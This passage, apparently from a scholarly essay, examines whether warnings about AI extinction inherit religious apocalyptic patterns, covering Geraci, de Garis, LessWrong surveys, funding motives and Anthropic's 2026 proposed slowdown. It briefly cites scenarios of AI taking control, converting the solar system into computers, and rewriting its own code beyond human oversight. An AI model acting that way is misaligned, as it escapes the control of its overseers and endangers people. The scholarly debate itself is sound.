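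Moynihan suspects that some people who fear AI want to fix one perfect set of values and spread it through the universe for good. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that. They call a civilisation locked for ever into this century's values "outright dystopian", and they want the future to be free to surprise people. Moynihan also suspects a wish to fill an empty universe with minds, and Yudkowsky and Soares clearly have that wish.

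### War and machine rule in Geraci's original group

Lagerkvist and colleagues say that the prophets of AI used to bring good news. This is true of Kurzweil, but the group Geraci described in 2010 also included men who expected terrible things.

One was Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also cites for the idea that robots might become gods. In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicts that people will divide over whether to build artilects, or artificial intellects, which are machines far more intelligent than humans. Cosmists will want to build them, and Terrans will fear that they might wipe humanity out. He thinks the two sides will fight a war late this century that kills billions. A summary of a recent interview that the Lifeboat Foundation posted describes him as still "torn" between the grandeur of such minds and their danger, and doubtful that people could keep control of machines that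 go on improving themselves.

Kevin Warwick opened *March of the Machines* (1997) with a picture of the year 2050, when machines rule and people serve them. He proposed that people become cyborgs partly as a defence, because people with computers in their brains might keep up with the machines and avoid being ruled by them. Even Marvin Minsky, whom Geraci lists as another supporter of the hopeful view, had thought about extinction. Moynihan's timeline records that in 2000 Minsky imagined an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. To get enough computing power, it might turn the whole solar system into a computer, including the people. Bostrom used the example of a paperclip-making machine to make the same point.

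De Garis forecasts a war among humans, while in Warwick's forecast humans are still alive. De Garis comes closest to the ancient pattern, since two opposed sides fight a final war over the arrival of godlike beings. Yudkowsky and Soares describe nothing similar. So a forecast of mass death did not exclude a writer from Geraci's group, as long as the writer also expected something magnificent to follow.

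According to Geraci, lawmakers included concerns about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines in the final text of the nanotechnology bill that Kurzweil had supported, which became law in 2003.

Yudkowsky's career complicates the turn from hope to doom, because he held both hope and fear from early on. Torres reports that in 1996 he predicted the singularity for 2021, which he soon changed to 2025, and that he also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. In the following decade he thought that his own team would build a superintelligence. A reviewer in the *New Statesman* (2025) observes that he has since "dramatically changed his mind". He now has a different view of what a superintelligence would do if people built one soon, but he still wants the same future.

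The change between 2010 and 2026 was therefore partly a change in what scholars looked for. Geraci defined his subject by its promises, so he had little reason to dwell on the billions of deaths de Garis predicted, whereas Lagerkvist and colleagues searched for doomsday themes and found them.

### What it costs to defend continuity

Scholars can still call extinction warnings apocalyptic by arguing that hope and doom are two halves of one pattern. Lagerkvist and colleagues hold a similar view, since they think that speakers on AI announce an end and a new beginning at once. But the halves don't fit together as they did in the ancient texts. Revelation predicts both disaster and paradise, and the one leads to the other. Thelot describes the time of suffering in such stories as a filter that usually leaves only the worthy alive. In the debate about AI, disaster and paradise are rival forecasts,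 since no paradise can follow if a machine kills everyone.

A scholar can still find the whole pattern in the debate by taking the disaster from Yudkowsky and the paradise from Kurzweil, but the pattern then no longer describes what any one person believes, and Geraci's claim was about the beliefs of particular writers. Altman has voiced both the hope and the fear, but he is only a partial exception because he too presents them as alternatives. Singler's suggestion that hope and despair come from one anxiety has a similar problem. It may explain why people have such thoughts, but two people can share an anxiety and believe quite different stories.

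Moynihan gives a more historical version of the two halves. He notes that the Greek word for "perfect", *teleios*, is related to words for an end and for dying. Christian thinkers came to believe that history was moving towards a perfection that would also end human life as we know it, and they disagreed about whether to hurry towards it. In the fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who thought they could become divine, threw off moral rules to get there sooner. In the twentieth century, the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote that the perfecting of intelligence required "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan sees the same split today between people who want to speed up AI and people who want to hold it back.

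On this account, fear was always part of the apocalyptic pattern, so a warning about AI could be apocalyptic without promising anything. But Gregory and the radicals both expected a divine future and disagreed only about the pace. Yudkowsky and Soares see nothing divine in the machine that fills the galaxies with puppet shows. Moynihan responds by defining perfection as the complete fulfilment of what a thing is, good or bad, so that even a murderer can be perfect. This definition preserves the likeness but removes most of its religious content, because Christians were waiting for a perfection that was good.

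Another possible reply is that a warning does offer salvation, in the chance to avert the disaster. Lagerkvist and colleagues find this kind of hope in Harari. They also borrow the term "premediation" from the media scholar Richard Grusin, who argues that stories about coming catastrophes make people anxious but also reassure them that someone has already foreseen the danger and come through it. This explains well how a frightening book can leave its readers feeling better, but it doesn't justify calling the warning "apocalyptic". The ancient writers wanted the present world to end, and Ezra would not have been comforted to hear that it would continue. If an extinction warning succeeds, nobody builds the machine and the present world goes on.

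The remaining choice is the broad definition, under which any prediction of global catastrophe is apocalyptic. The book by Yudkowsky and Soares then qualifies, as do Lalande's calculation about the comet and the work of the NASA staff who track asteroids. A scholar may define the word that way, but the comparison with Jewish and Christian texts then adds nothing, and that comparison was what a scholar of religion could contribute.

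Moynihan's own conclusion is more modest and easier to defend. He thinks that some people's hopes for AI retain traces of the old apocalypses, and that these traces can distort a fear that is otherwise new. A scholar who accepts this has to separate the hopes in a text from the prediction. In Yudkowsky and Soares's case, that means separating the wish for stars full of joy from the argument that everyone will die. The 2023 statement on extinction contains no such hopes, so on this view nothing in it would be apocalyptic.

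## Inherited from religion or only similar to it?

The claim that hopes for AI retain traces of the ancient apocalypses is a historical one. Two stories can be alike without either having influenced the other, and a writer can borrow from an old story and still have independent reasons for a belief. There are therefore three separate claims. Resemblance means only that people who write about AI say the same kinds of things as the ancient authors. Inheritance means that they got the pattern from those authors, directly or indirectly. Dependence means that they would not hold their views about AI if the pattern had never reached them.

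A reader can check for resemblance by comparing the texts. Showing inheritance requires evidence of what a writer read or learned as a child, or else a shared detail too odd for two people to have invented separately. Editors of ancient manuscripts reason the same way. Two copies with the same correct wording may be independent, but if both contain the same strange mistake, one scribe probably copied the other or both copied the same source. Dependence is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what people would have thought about AI without the religious pattern. To test it, a scholar would have to find people who had never encountered that pattern and ask them about AI.

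Thelot's six stages require only a resemblance to religion. Singler's "epistemic osmosis", the prophetic memory of Lagerkvist and colleagues, and Ali's argument that AI continues a crusading tradition are all claims of inheritance. Moynihan's claim is narrower, since he thinks people inherited the old questions about history but not the answers.

Geraci claims that apocalyptic AI both resembles religion and inherits ideas from it, and his wording sometimes suggests that it depends on religion. In his second publication of 2010, he calls the belief in uploading "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". By the end of the article, he concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds into robots by studying ancient Christianity, and maintains only that one can see in hindsight how the wish arose from it. This is a considerably weaker claim. If engineers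 had dreamed of cloning themselves instead, a scholar could have traced that wish to the resurrection just as easily.

### Noble on technology and salvation

David Noble, whom both Geraci and Ali cite, wrote the longest history of such an inheritance. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he argued that Europeans began to value the practical arts for religious reasons in the early Middle Ages and that engineers never entirely lost this attitude. On his account, medieval monks came to think that practical skill could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost, and Francis Bacon later hoped that science would restore Adam's dominion over nature. Noble traced this hope into the twentieth century, with chapters on nuclear weapons, space travel, AI and genetic engineering.

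Joachim of Fiore, the monk who identified Saladin as an Antichrist figure, contributed the idea that history improves. He divided history into three ages, one for each person of the Trinity. The age of the Father, under the law of the Old Testament, had ended with Christ. The age of the Son, under the clergy, was nearly over. In the age of the Holy Spirit, which Joachim expected soon, people would understand God directly and monks would lead them. Most earlier theologians had followed Augustine, who expected no better age before the end of the world.

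Joachim said little about machines. Noble connects him to technology through later friars, especially Roger Bacon, who urged the pope to support the study of inventions because the Antichrist would use them too. In a modern parallel, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, remarked that people who talk about information could be talking about the Holy Spirit. But Kelly is a Christian, so he probably made the comparison knowingly.

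Joachim's last age resembles the future in the robotics books because in both, history progresses towards a stage when spirit or mind is free, but the details differ. Moravec describes two stages to come, and Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, starting with physics and chemistry. Neither scheme contains the kind of unusual detail that would show it was copied from Joachim.

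Noble's method has a more general weakness. Until the eighteenth century almost every European inventor was a Christian, so inventors gave Christian reasons for their work, as farmers and soldiers did for theirs. Chinese craftsmen developed gunpowder, printing and the compass without believing in a coming new Jerusalem. Noble shows that Christians once had religious motives for building machines, but later engineers may have continued the work without those motives.

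Frank Tipler, a physicist whom DeLashmutt discusses alongside Kurzweil and Moravec, certainly took his central term, the "Omega Point", from the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler argued that computers near the end of the universe would resurrect everyone who had ever lived. Geraci's articles contain no equally direct evidence that Moravec or Kurzweil borrowed from religion.

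### Robots in Japan

Geraci relies instead on a comparison with Japan. If Christianity influenced what Westerners expect of robots, people in a country with other religions should expect something else. In Shinto, spiritual power, or *kami*, can be present in trees, rocks, rivers, people and manufactured objects, so a robot can have a spirit too. Geraci quotes the roboticist Minoru Asada, who says that Japanese people think of an object as "a friend or partner" and not as a machine.

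When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers offered flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. It looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. Geraci cautions that this claim means less than it seems to, because the buddha-nature is in everything, and Mori himself denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever become conscious.

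Nobody in these examples wants to escape the body or expects the present world to end, which fits the view that such ideas are inherited from religion. Geraci also answers the objection that few Japanese call themselves religious. He cites Ian Reader, a specialist in Japanese religions, who found that people there absorb religious ideas without recognising them as religious. Singler and Lagerkvist say much the same about Westerners, but Reader can point to rituals that people still perform.

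The comparison is uneven, however. For the West, Geraci chose authors who promise immortality, while for Japan he chose factory workers and popular books whose authors, he says, are not necessarily driven by religious impulses. American factory workers did not expect to upload their minds either. The United States and Japan also differ in much besides religion. For example, the American military paid for a large part of early AI research, while Japanese companies wanted robots for their assembly lines.

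Japan also has stories about endings and new bodies. Many Japanese Buddhists have believed that they live in a last, degenerate age of the Buddha's teaching, and that a future buddha will one day renew it. The manga *Ghost in the Shell*, which began in 1989, has characters whose minds live in artificial bodies.

Even Japan's special warmth towards robots is doubtful. In a seven-country survey published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found that Japanese respondents were not particularly positive about robots and that Americans were the least negative. About half of the respondents belonged to online groups for fans of a robot dog, so they were hardly typical, but the result is still a reason not to rely on anecdotes. Geraci wrote in 2010 that the work on Japan needed "considerably more data".

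### Geraci in India

He also wrote then that nobody knew how Indian religions might affect robotics, and he later went to India to find out. In an essay for the International Society for Science and Religion, he describes the five months he spent at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 2012 and 2013. He interviewed nearly a hundred scientists and engineers from universities, companies and hacker groups, and used the results in *Temples of Modernity* (2018). Dozens of them told him that religion and science had nothing to do with each other in India, yet many of their institutions hold a yearly festival whose name translates as "worship of the machines". He found that most Indian scientists rejected the idea of mind uploading, although young Indians were beginning to look into it.

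The rejection is weak evidence for inheritance. People from mostly Hindu families didn't share a hope that Geraci traces to Christianity, but American roboticists are seldom enthusiasts either. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. To show that religion makes a difference, Geraci would need to ask similar groups in both countries the same question and compare how many said yes.

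Geraci compares the United States and India in his book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The publisher's synopsis (reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's) presents Apocalyptic AI as an ideology that has accompanied the technology in the United States for decades and has now arrived in India. One chapter, *Waiting for the End of the World*, covers technology and history in the Indian struggle for independence, a period to which his earlier fieldwork had also led him. According to the ISSR essay, nationalists dreamed of science as religious work for the salvation of the nation, and some answered British claims of superiority by saying that ancient Indians had already invented advanced technology. Indians therefore had their own connection between technology and salvation before Kurzweil's books reached them.

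In a 2016 article, *A tale of two futures*, Geraci argued that promises of salvation through technology "can draw equally" on Christian views of time in the United States and Hindu views of time in India. In the Christian view, history runs in a line from creation to the New Jerusalem. In the usual Hindu view, time moves in cycles of four ages, each worse than the one before. The present age is the last of the four, and when it ends, the god Vishnu will return on a white horse and a good age will begin again.

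This finding counts against dependence, because if people can hold the same hope with either a linear or a cyclical view of history, the hope doesn't require a linear one. It also changes what inheritance would mean in India, where someone who takes up the idea of mind uploading has probably learned of it from an American book or film rather than in church. Even if the idea originally came from Christianity, it can now spread to people who know little about Christianity.

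Geraci warns in the ISSR essay that readers can't simply extend his observations to all Indians or all Hindus, and he describes what he found as "local versions of global trends".

### What LessWrong's users grew up with

The best numbers on religious upbringing come from the 2016 LessWrong survey. Singler reports that 84.2 per cent of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 29.9 per cent came from families without religion. So more than half of the respondents had left their families' religion. Inheritance could have happened if people learned a religion at home, rejected its doctrines and kept its way of telling history.

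But most people in the surrounding population also had religious families. In *Religious upbringing and childhood education*, Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) found for the Pew Research Center that 86 per cent of American adults grew up in a religion, as did 81 per cent of those born in the 1990s. LessWrong's users seem to have come from less religious homes than other Americans, but the gap is uncertain because the two surveys asked different questions and only a little over half of LessWrong's respondents lived in the United States. Strikingly many of LessWrong's users left their childhood religion, whereas 20 per cent of Americans have exchanged a childhood religion for none, according to Religion News Service's *Why do some people stay in their faith and others leave?*

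A newer comparison, *the general social survey and the acx survey*, covers readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in the same community. In 2025, 39 per cent of them had a Protestant background and 27 per cent a Catholic one, against 48 and 31 per cent of the American public. The main difference was that 11 per cent had a Jewish background, compared with 1 per cent of the public. The author warns that the analysis is rough. If it is roughly right, a Christian upbringing can't explain why these readers discuss superintelligence more than other Americans do, because that upbringing is at least as common among the public.

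A "religious background" may also involve very little religion. In the *2014 Survey Results* from LessWrong, 36 per cent of respondents described their families as lukewarm theists, and 26 per cent as committed ones. A child of lukewarm Protestants may hear the Christmas story every year without ever reading the book of Revelation. Yudkowsky, who has written about growing up in an Orthodox Jewish family, would have learned the Hebrew Bible and the hope of resurrection, but not Revelation or 4 Ezra, which survives because Christians copied it.

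The same survey allows a partial test. It asked people how far they agreed with the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is to make superintelligence safe. Agreement had a correlation of −0.10 with belief in God (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match), so believers were slightly less sympathetic. Its correlation with thinking that someone alive today might live for a thousand years was 0.29, which fits Singler's view that hope and fear about technology belong together. But both results are about what people believed as adults, so they don't show whether people inherited these ideas from what they learned as children.

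These figures also cover everyone who answered, and most of them weren't chiefly worried about AI. In 2014, 16 per cent chose AI as the most likely global catastrophe, while 21 per cent chose an engineered pandemic. The organisers of the 2016 survey asked about family religion and feared catastrophes, and published a dataset. Singler doesn't report whether users from religious homes fear AI more than other users do, but anyone could use the dataset to check.

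### Other explanations of the likeness

People everywhere fear death. Gilgamesh, the hero of a Mesopotamian poem much older than any apocalyptic text, travels to the edge of the world in search of eternal life, and the first emperor of China sent ships to find an elixir. An engineer can hope to live forever without getting the idea from Christianity. The fear of death explains uploading well, but it doesn't explain Moravec's Mind Fire, because a person can want to survive without wanting the whole universe to think.

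Any forecast of radical change also has a before and an after, and a forecaster who welcomes the change will usually describe the present as worse than the future, as a Victorian railway prospectus did. This makes two of Geraci's features, alienation and the new world, less remarkable. It doesn't explain the promise that matter will be abolished or the claim that the laws of nature guarantee the change, neither of which appeared in a railway prospectus.

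The AI writers would say they reached their conclusions by thinking about machines. They argue that computers keep improving and a brain is a physical system, so machines will eventually do whatever brains do. Samuel Butler reasoned similarly in 1863, when he applied Darwin's new theory to machinery and concluded that machines would one day rule over people. Alan Turing mentioned Butler in 1951 when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Such reasoning about machines is nearly enough to explain warnings of extinction, because they contain little else that needs explaining.

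Butler's article also shows that a forecast can combine reasoning with religious inheritance. Butler, a clergyman's son who had given up plans to become a priest, wrote that sin, shame and sorrow would have no place among the "glorious creatures" to come. He took the argument from Darwin, but the description sounds like a sermon. A scholar who finds religious language in a forecast may therefore have explained how its author describes the future, but not why the author expects it.

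People can also pick up the apocalyptic pattern from popular culture. Geraci found that quite a few graduate students at Carnegie Mellon knew the promises of Apocalyptic AI from science fiction. Lagerkvist and colleagues note that films and other media often pass on the apocalyptic outlook by allusion, without any explicit link to the Bible. The second *Terminator* film is subtitled *Judgment Day*. An engineer who learned the pattern from it did inherit something, but a viewer from an atheist family or from Bangalore could inherit it the same way.

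### Testing an unconscious memory

Lagerkvist and colleagues define prophetic memory as unconscious and write that their definition keeps it "in the dark". An unconscious memory can still leave evidence. Psychologists have found that some patients with severe amnesia improve from day to day at tracing a shape in a mirror, while saying each time that they have never tried it. The psychologists know a memory exists because they gave the patients the practice and measured the improvement.

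Lagerkvist and colleagues don't establish which speakers learned the biblical pattern, or compare those who did with speakers who never learned it. Also, nothing a speaker says could count against the theory, as their reading of Harari's denial showed.

They do make one claim that could be proved false, which is that their subjects' shared cultural background affects how they think about AI. If so, people from other backgrounds should think about it differently. Lagerkvist and colleagues cite research showing that culture affects people's expectations of AI. But culture includes politics, films and the job market as well as the Bible, and a difference between countries could come from any of them.

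A better test could use a method that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett made famous in the 1930s. Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American story from memory. In some experiments, each person read the previous person's version and retold it. As they retold the story, people replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, so canoes became boats. They were trying to repeat the story accurately and didn't notice their changes.

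A researcher could do the same with a forecast about AI. The chains would start from a plain statement that machines may soon design better machines and that nobody knows what will happen next. Some chains would consist of people raised as practising Christians, and others of people raised as Hindus, as Buddhists or without religion. Each group would also retell a forecast about a pandemic, to show whether any change was specific to AI. Readers who didn't know which group had produced a version would look for additions that the facts about machines don't require, such as a judge, a chosen few who survive, a messenger whom nobody believes, or a short paradise before the final one.

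These additions should appear more often in the Christian chains if people inherit the pattern from a religious upbringing, and about equally often in all the chains if the likeness is a coincidence. The researcher would also have to ask what the participants had read and watched. If that predicted the additions better than upbringing did, the pattern would be coming from novels and films. People who had never seen a film about killer robots would be hard to find, so this part of the study would probably work best with older people in places where few such films were shown.

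It would take a different experiment to test whether the forecast depends on a religious upbringing. Researchers would give people the argument that a superintelligence might kill everyone, without any story around it, and ask how likely they thought that was. If people raised without religion gave much the same answers as people raised with it, the forecast would not depend on a religious upbringing, even if the two groups described the end of the world in very different words.

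## Whose interests apocalyptic talk about AI serves

Scholars can ask who gains from apocalyptic talk about AI without settling where it came from. Ali argued that white people in the West gain. Most others say the speakers do, because promises of paradise and threats of extinction bring them money and authority. Geraci made a mild form of this claim about the promises in 2010. Since 2023 critics have applied it to the threats, and some think the speakers seek these gains deliberately.

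### Roboticists and Second Life

In the abstract of his 2010 book, Geraci says Apocalyptic AI matters to science because it "promotes public and private funding for robotics and AI". He looked for its influence during a summer among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec had retired by then and wouldn't meet him. Geraci recalls that Moravec replied he was "too busy making it happen" to talk about it, in an interview on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness titled *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*.

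Geraci concedes that most robotics research in the West doesn't depend on apocalyptic promises. A firefighting robot works equally well whether or not its builder expects to live for ever. In his 2010 article, Geraci doesn't report how many working roboticists shared the beliefs. His figure of 30 per cent is the share of hobbyists who had read one of the books, not the share who believed it. He suspects that faith in the singularity is more common among AI researchers, but his only evidence is a few conference sessions and Lanier's remark about the researchers' bookshelves.

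Within the profession, such talk could damage a reputation. In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, Geraci says that "serious" roboticists largely ignored Moravec's early writing. For Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, a reporter approached four well-known roboticists, who all declined to talk. A fifth said anonymously that people in the field feared for their credibility. Moravec and Kurzweil got their authority mainly from the public.

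Geraci found more believers in Second Life, an online world where people use bodies they have designed. He joined in 2007, after his wife, also a scholar of religion, had gone in to see whether people were building churches and found that they were. He attended transhumanist meetings there until 2009 and, according to Prisco, became good friends with many of the people he was studying. Engadget reported a preliminary result from his first survey of users, in which 20 per cent said Second Life would be an attractive alternative to earthly life if they could upload their minds into it. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not have been typical, and finding the idea attractive doesn't mean they expected it to happen.

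Geraci's fieldwork in Second Life includes little about money, but it shows what the promises did for the people who heard them. Second Life has no set goal, and Geraci noticed that newcomers who couldn't work out what to do there didn't enjoy it. Apocalyptic AI gave some residents a purpose. Later critics, who concentrate on what the speakers gain, seldom mention this benefit to the audience.

### Government money and Singularity University

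Geraci's evidence about funding comes from Washington and California. In 2001 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, co-sponsored a conference on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, who both held senior posts at the foundation, edited the proceedings and argued in their introduction that enhancing human performance should be a national priority at all levels of education. Bainbridge later helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers. In 2007 a report by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress cited Kurzweil, discussed the singularity and concluded that the effects of nanotechnology on society were "difficult to overestimate".

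So the ideas reached officials, and at least one official already believed them. It is harder to show that the ideas brought in money. The spending increase Geraci reports was for nanotechnology, and he credits other advocates as well as Kurzweil. Some of those others may have wanted better materials and had no interest in immortality. The publisher's description of Geraci's book makes the stronger claim that Apocalyptic AI helped to "prioritize" robotics and AI research at the foundation, but his article doesn't compare the foundation's spending on those fields before and after.

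Geraci's most dramatic example is Singularity University, which Kurzweil and several partners set up at a NASA research park in California with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, which lasted nine weeks. Executives could take a ten-day course instead. The students used Kurzweil's books as textbooks, and advisers to the president of Israel and the prime minister of Canada were interested in the university. Peter Diamandis, the vice-chancellor, said it would give executives "forward looking radar" for technologies that might transform their industries within five to ten years.

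The number of applicants is good evidence of prestige, but not of how many expected to upload their minds. The courses also covered energy, medicine, law and finance, and attending one offered useful contacts. Geraci himself had doubts. In an August 2011 post on the blog page headed *worst news in robotics...ever*, he hoped that the university would do more than create business opportunities and "provide Ray Kurzweil with a check", though he thought it was too early to tell. He also complained, much more sharply than anywhere in his article, that most roboticists and AI scientists who address the public promise a magical world and then "pass a tin cup".

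People who hoped for the singularity were closely connected in those years to people who feared it. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records that Kurzweil's Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit conference from the organisation that became Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now known for its warnings about AI.

### The charge against the warnings

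Lagerkvist and colleagues write that stories of an AI apocalypse "seem to attract more rather than less investment in AI". They give no investment figures and rely mainly on a 2023 CNN analysis, according to which executives who warned of extinction were also racing to put AI into products. This shows that the warnings didn't stop the investment. To show that they attracted it, a scholar would need investors who said the danger had persuaded them, or evidence that companies whose leaders gave such warnings raised more money than similar companies whose leaders didn't.

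According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in the spring of 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, with the explicit aim of funding research towards AGI. But investors also had an ordinary reason to invest, because OpenAI was selling a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

In *Conjuring the End* (2025), Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, suggests how apocalyptic talk about AI might raise money. She argues that people who keep hearing that AI will save or destroy the world come to think of it as inevitable. A start-up that says it can build such AI then looks more valuable, and its early investors make large gains, which help to pay for lobbying. In her view the story is "ultimately, about money", and it serves both effective altruists who worry about extinction and people who want to speed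 AI up. As an example, she cites the "Apocalypse Ball", a party that Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, held in October 2024, to which it invited "the most dedicated doomers" and their opponents.

Schwarz's explanation depends on inevitability, so it best fits people who say that AI is coming whatever anyone does. It fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he wants governments to forbid superintelligence. An investor who believed Yudkowsky would expect an AI company either to be closed by law or to build a product that kills its customers.

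The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the charge most harshly in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Johnson quotes them in his essay for Religion News Service. They accept that some people who signed public statements about AI risk are genuinely worried. Others, they say, are running a con, using the supposed danger as "a splashy way to hype their power". They name Musk and Altman, who want investment in their companies, and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who they say wants funding for his research centre. They add that nearly all "Doomers" think AI development is a net good, which is true of Altman but not of anyone who wants the work stopped.

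In Becker's version, as Johnson reports it, even sincere warnings serve the industry, because they make AI seem powerful. Johnson adds the example of a Super Bowl commercial for Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, in which the assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. Amazon evidently thought that jokes about murderous AI would help sell the product. But the jokes work only if viewers don't really fear Alexa+, so the commercial is poor evidence that real fear sells products.

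Torres's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, published in Truthdig, focuses more on power and belief than on money. Some scholars use the term "Armageddon Lobby" for American Christians whose expectations about the end of the world influence US policy in the Middle East. Torres argues that Silicon Valley now has a second such lobby, which may be more powerful, and that its members expect digital beings to replace humanity. Musk, for example, has called humanity a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence".

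Torres's evidence makes it harder to believe in a con. In 2018 Altman was one of 25 people who signed up with a company called Nectome to have their brains preserved so that they could be digitised later, which suggests that he probably means what he says about uploading. Torres also ends the article by warning that companies like OpenAI are pushing humanity towards extinction, and argues that people should try to stop them as urgently as they would an asteroid. Bender and Hanna's explanation can't apply to this warning, since Torres is attacking the AI companies and wants nobody to invest in them.

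### Effect and motive

Saying that apocalyptic talk about AI brings in money is different from saying that people talk this way to get it. A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to seek a second opinion, but it doesn't show that the speaker invented the danger. Evidence of motive would have to come from what speakers say in private, or from what they do when their warnings and their interests conflict.

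In the podcast, Geraci says he thinks Moravec and Kurzweil used religious language on purpose. If he is right, unconscious prophetic memory doesn't explain their choice of words. His view is some evidence about their intentions but not about greed, because a writer can deliberately borrow from the Bible to suit what he wants to say, without thinking about his income.

Geraci is more suspicious of what the promises leave out. Moravec expected that everyone would own shares in the companies whose robots did all the work. Geraci couldn't see why the inventor of such a robot would give the shares away, and he says much the same about Musk's assurance that nobody needs to save for retirement. He remarks that if everyone is going to have a share, the sharing might as well start now. On this view, the promise can serve the owners even if they believe it, because people who expect to be rich later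 may not ask for anything now.

In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) compares AI experts with the scientists who advised governments on nuclear weapons. Matias cites the naval officer Michael Axel, who argues that officials had to rely on the scientists' speculative forecasts because armies so rarely used the weapons. Matias concludes that any argument between experts about the science of AI is "also a fight over who will get money and influence". The comparison explains well how people who forecast disaster gain authority, since nobody has experience of a superintelligence either.

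The question of whose interests this talk serves applies to scholars of religion too. In 2011 the National Science Foundation gave Geraci a grant to study transcendence in virtual worlds. Lagerkvist's work on prophetic memory was funded by a Swedish research programme, "At the End of the World", and by another that supports research on AI and society. This funding is not a reason to reject their findings. Grba (2026), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, lists "opportunistic temptations" as only one cause of speculation about AI, alongside vague theories and the speakers' own worldviews. That explanation is more plausible than one based on money alone.

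### Anthropic's delay and its proposed slowdown

If extinction talk were only advertising, AI companies should be willing to talk about the danger but not to give anything up because of it. Two steps Anthropic took in 2026 are a partial test of this.

According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic's leaders were so worried in April about the hacking ability of their Mythos model that they delayed its general release. They first gave it to corporations such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which were supposed to develop defences and share them. A critic can say that a company's fear of releasing a model is the best advertisement for it. A defender can answer that Anthropic delayed sales to everyone else, though it could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway. Because the worry was about hacking, the delay is only indirect evidence about warnings that everyone will die.

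In June Anthropic responded to a larger danger, that an AI might rewrite its own code without human knowledge or oversight, by proposing a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown in development. Dispatches grants that this may be radical by the industry's standards but criticizes it as too little, saying it seems like "a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse". Bender and Hanna, by contrast, accuse companies of exaggerating the danger.

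Both kinds of critic can point out that the slowdown would be optional, so a company loses nothing by proposing it. If every company did join, none would lose ground to the others, so the proposal could serve Anthropic's interests even if its leaders were sincere. But a slowdown would also hold back the products that Anthropic's investors are paying for, which makes it an odd thing to suggest if the only aim is to attract investment. A slowdown that seriously hurt the company and that somebody else had the power to enforce would be better evidence of motive.

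### People without an AI company

Many people who warn of extinction have no stake in an AI company. Before there was an AI industry, Turing said that machines would take control. Zeng Yi works for a Chinese state academy, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then the main funder of research on the general problem of AI safety, relied mostly on donations. The book's author lived on a pension.

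They may still have interests. A charity needs donors who take its cause seriously, and the 2014 book's author hoped that public awareness of the danger would lead to public funding for research into preventing it. Bender and Hanna are right that warnings can attract money for research centres. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. This is a much clearer case of fear attracting money than anything Lagerkvist and colleagues cite. But ten years later OpenAI set out to raise 4,000 times as much by promising to build AGI.

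## Does a religious pattern count against a prediction?

A warning can be true even if it is profitable or sounds like an old religious story. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot concluded directly from this resemblance to religion that warnings about AI matter less, but most scholars of religion don't make that inference. The people who have defended it most openly wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for members of that movement.

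### The argument from failed prophecy

In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) compared religious claims that an apocalypse is near with the claim that a superintelligence will soon arrive and transform the world. Many people have predicted that gods would overturn or end the world, and as far as anyone knows, all of those predictions have been wrong.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, which appeared on the forum later that year, sets out the argument in more detail. Its author, who uses the name Ember, was about to begin the final year of an undergraduate degree in philosophy and religious studies, and first wrote the paper for a religious studies class. The argument has four premises:

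1. Predictions about AI have the same form as religious predictions of the end of the world.
2. The religious predictions have always failed.
3. A new prediction of that form deserves little trust unless the people making it can show how it differs and why the difference makes it more reliable.
4. The people who make predictions about AI can't show this.

Ember thinks climate scientists can meet the condition in the third premise. Seventeen climate models published between 1970 and 2000 all correctly projected warming, and ten came close to the actual amount. Evangelical Christians who expect the end of the world soon can't meet the condition, because they rely on the Bible, which has no record of producing accurate dates.

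Ember considers AI researchers closer to the evangelicals because of the field's broken promises. In a 1973 report on British AI research, James Lighthill found that most people in the field felt disappointed by the previous 25 years. A Japanese government ministry spent $850 million on the Fifth Generation project, which had achieved little when it ended in 1992. Ember thinks researchers keep promising too much because they have absorbed the apocalyptic tradition that Geraci described.

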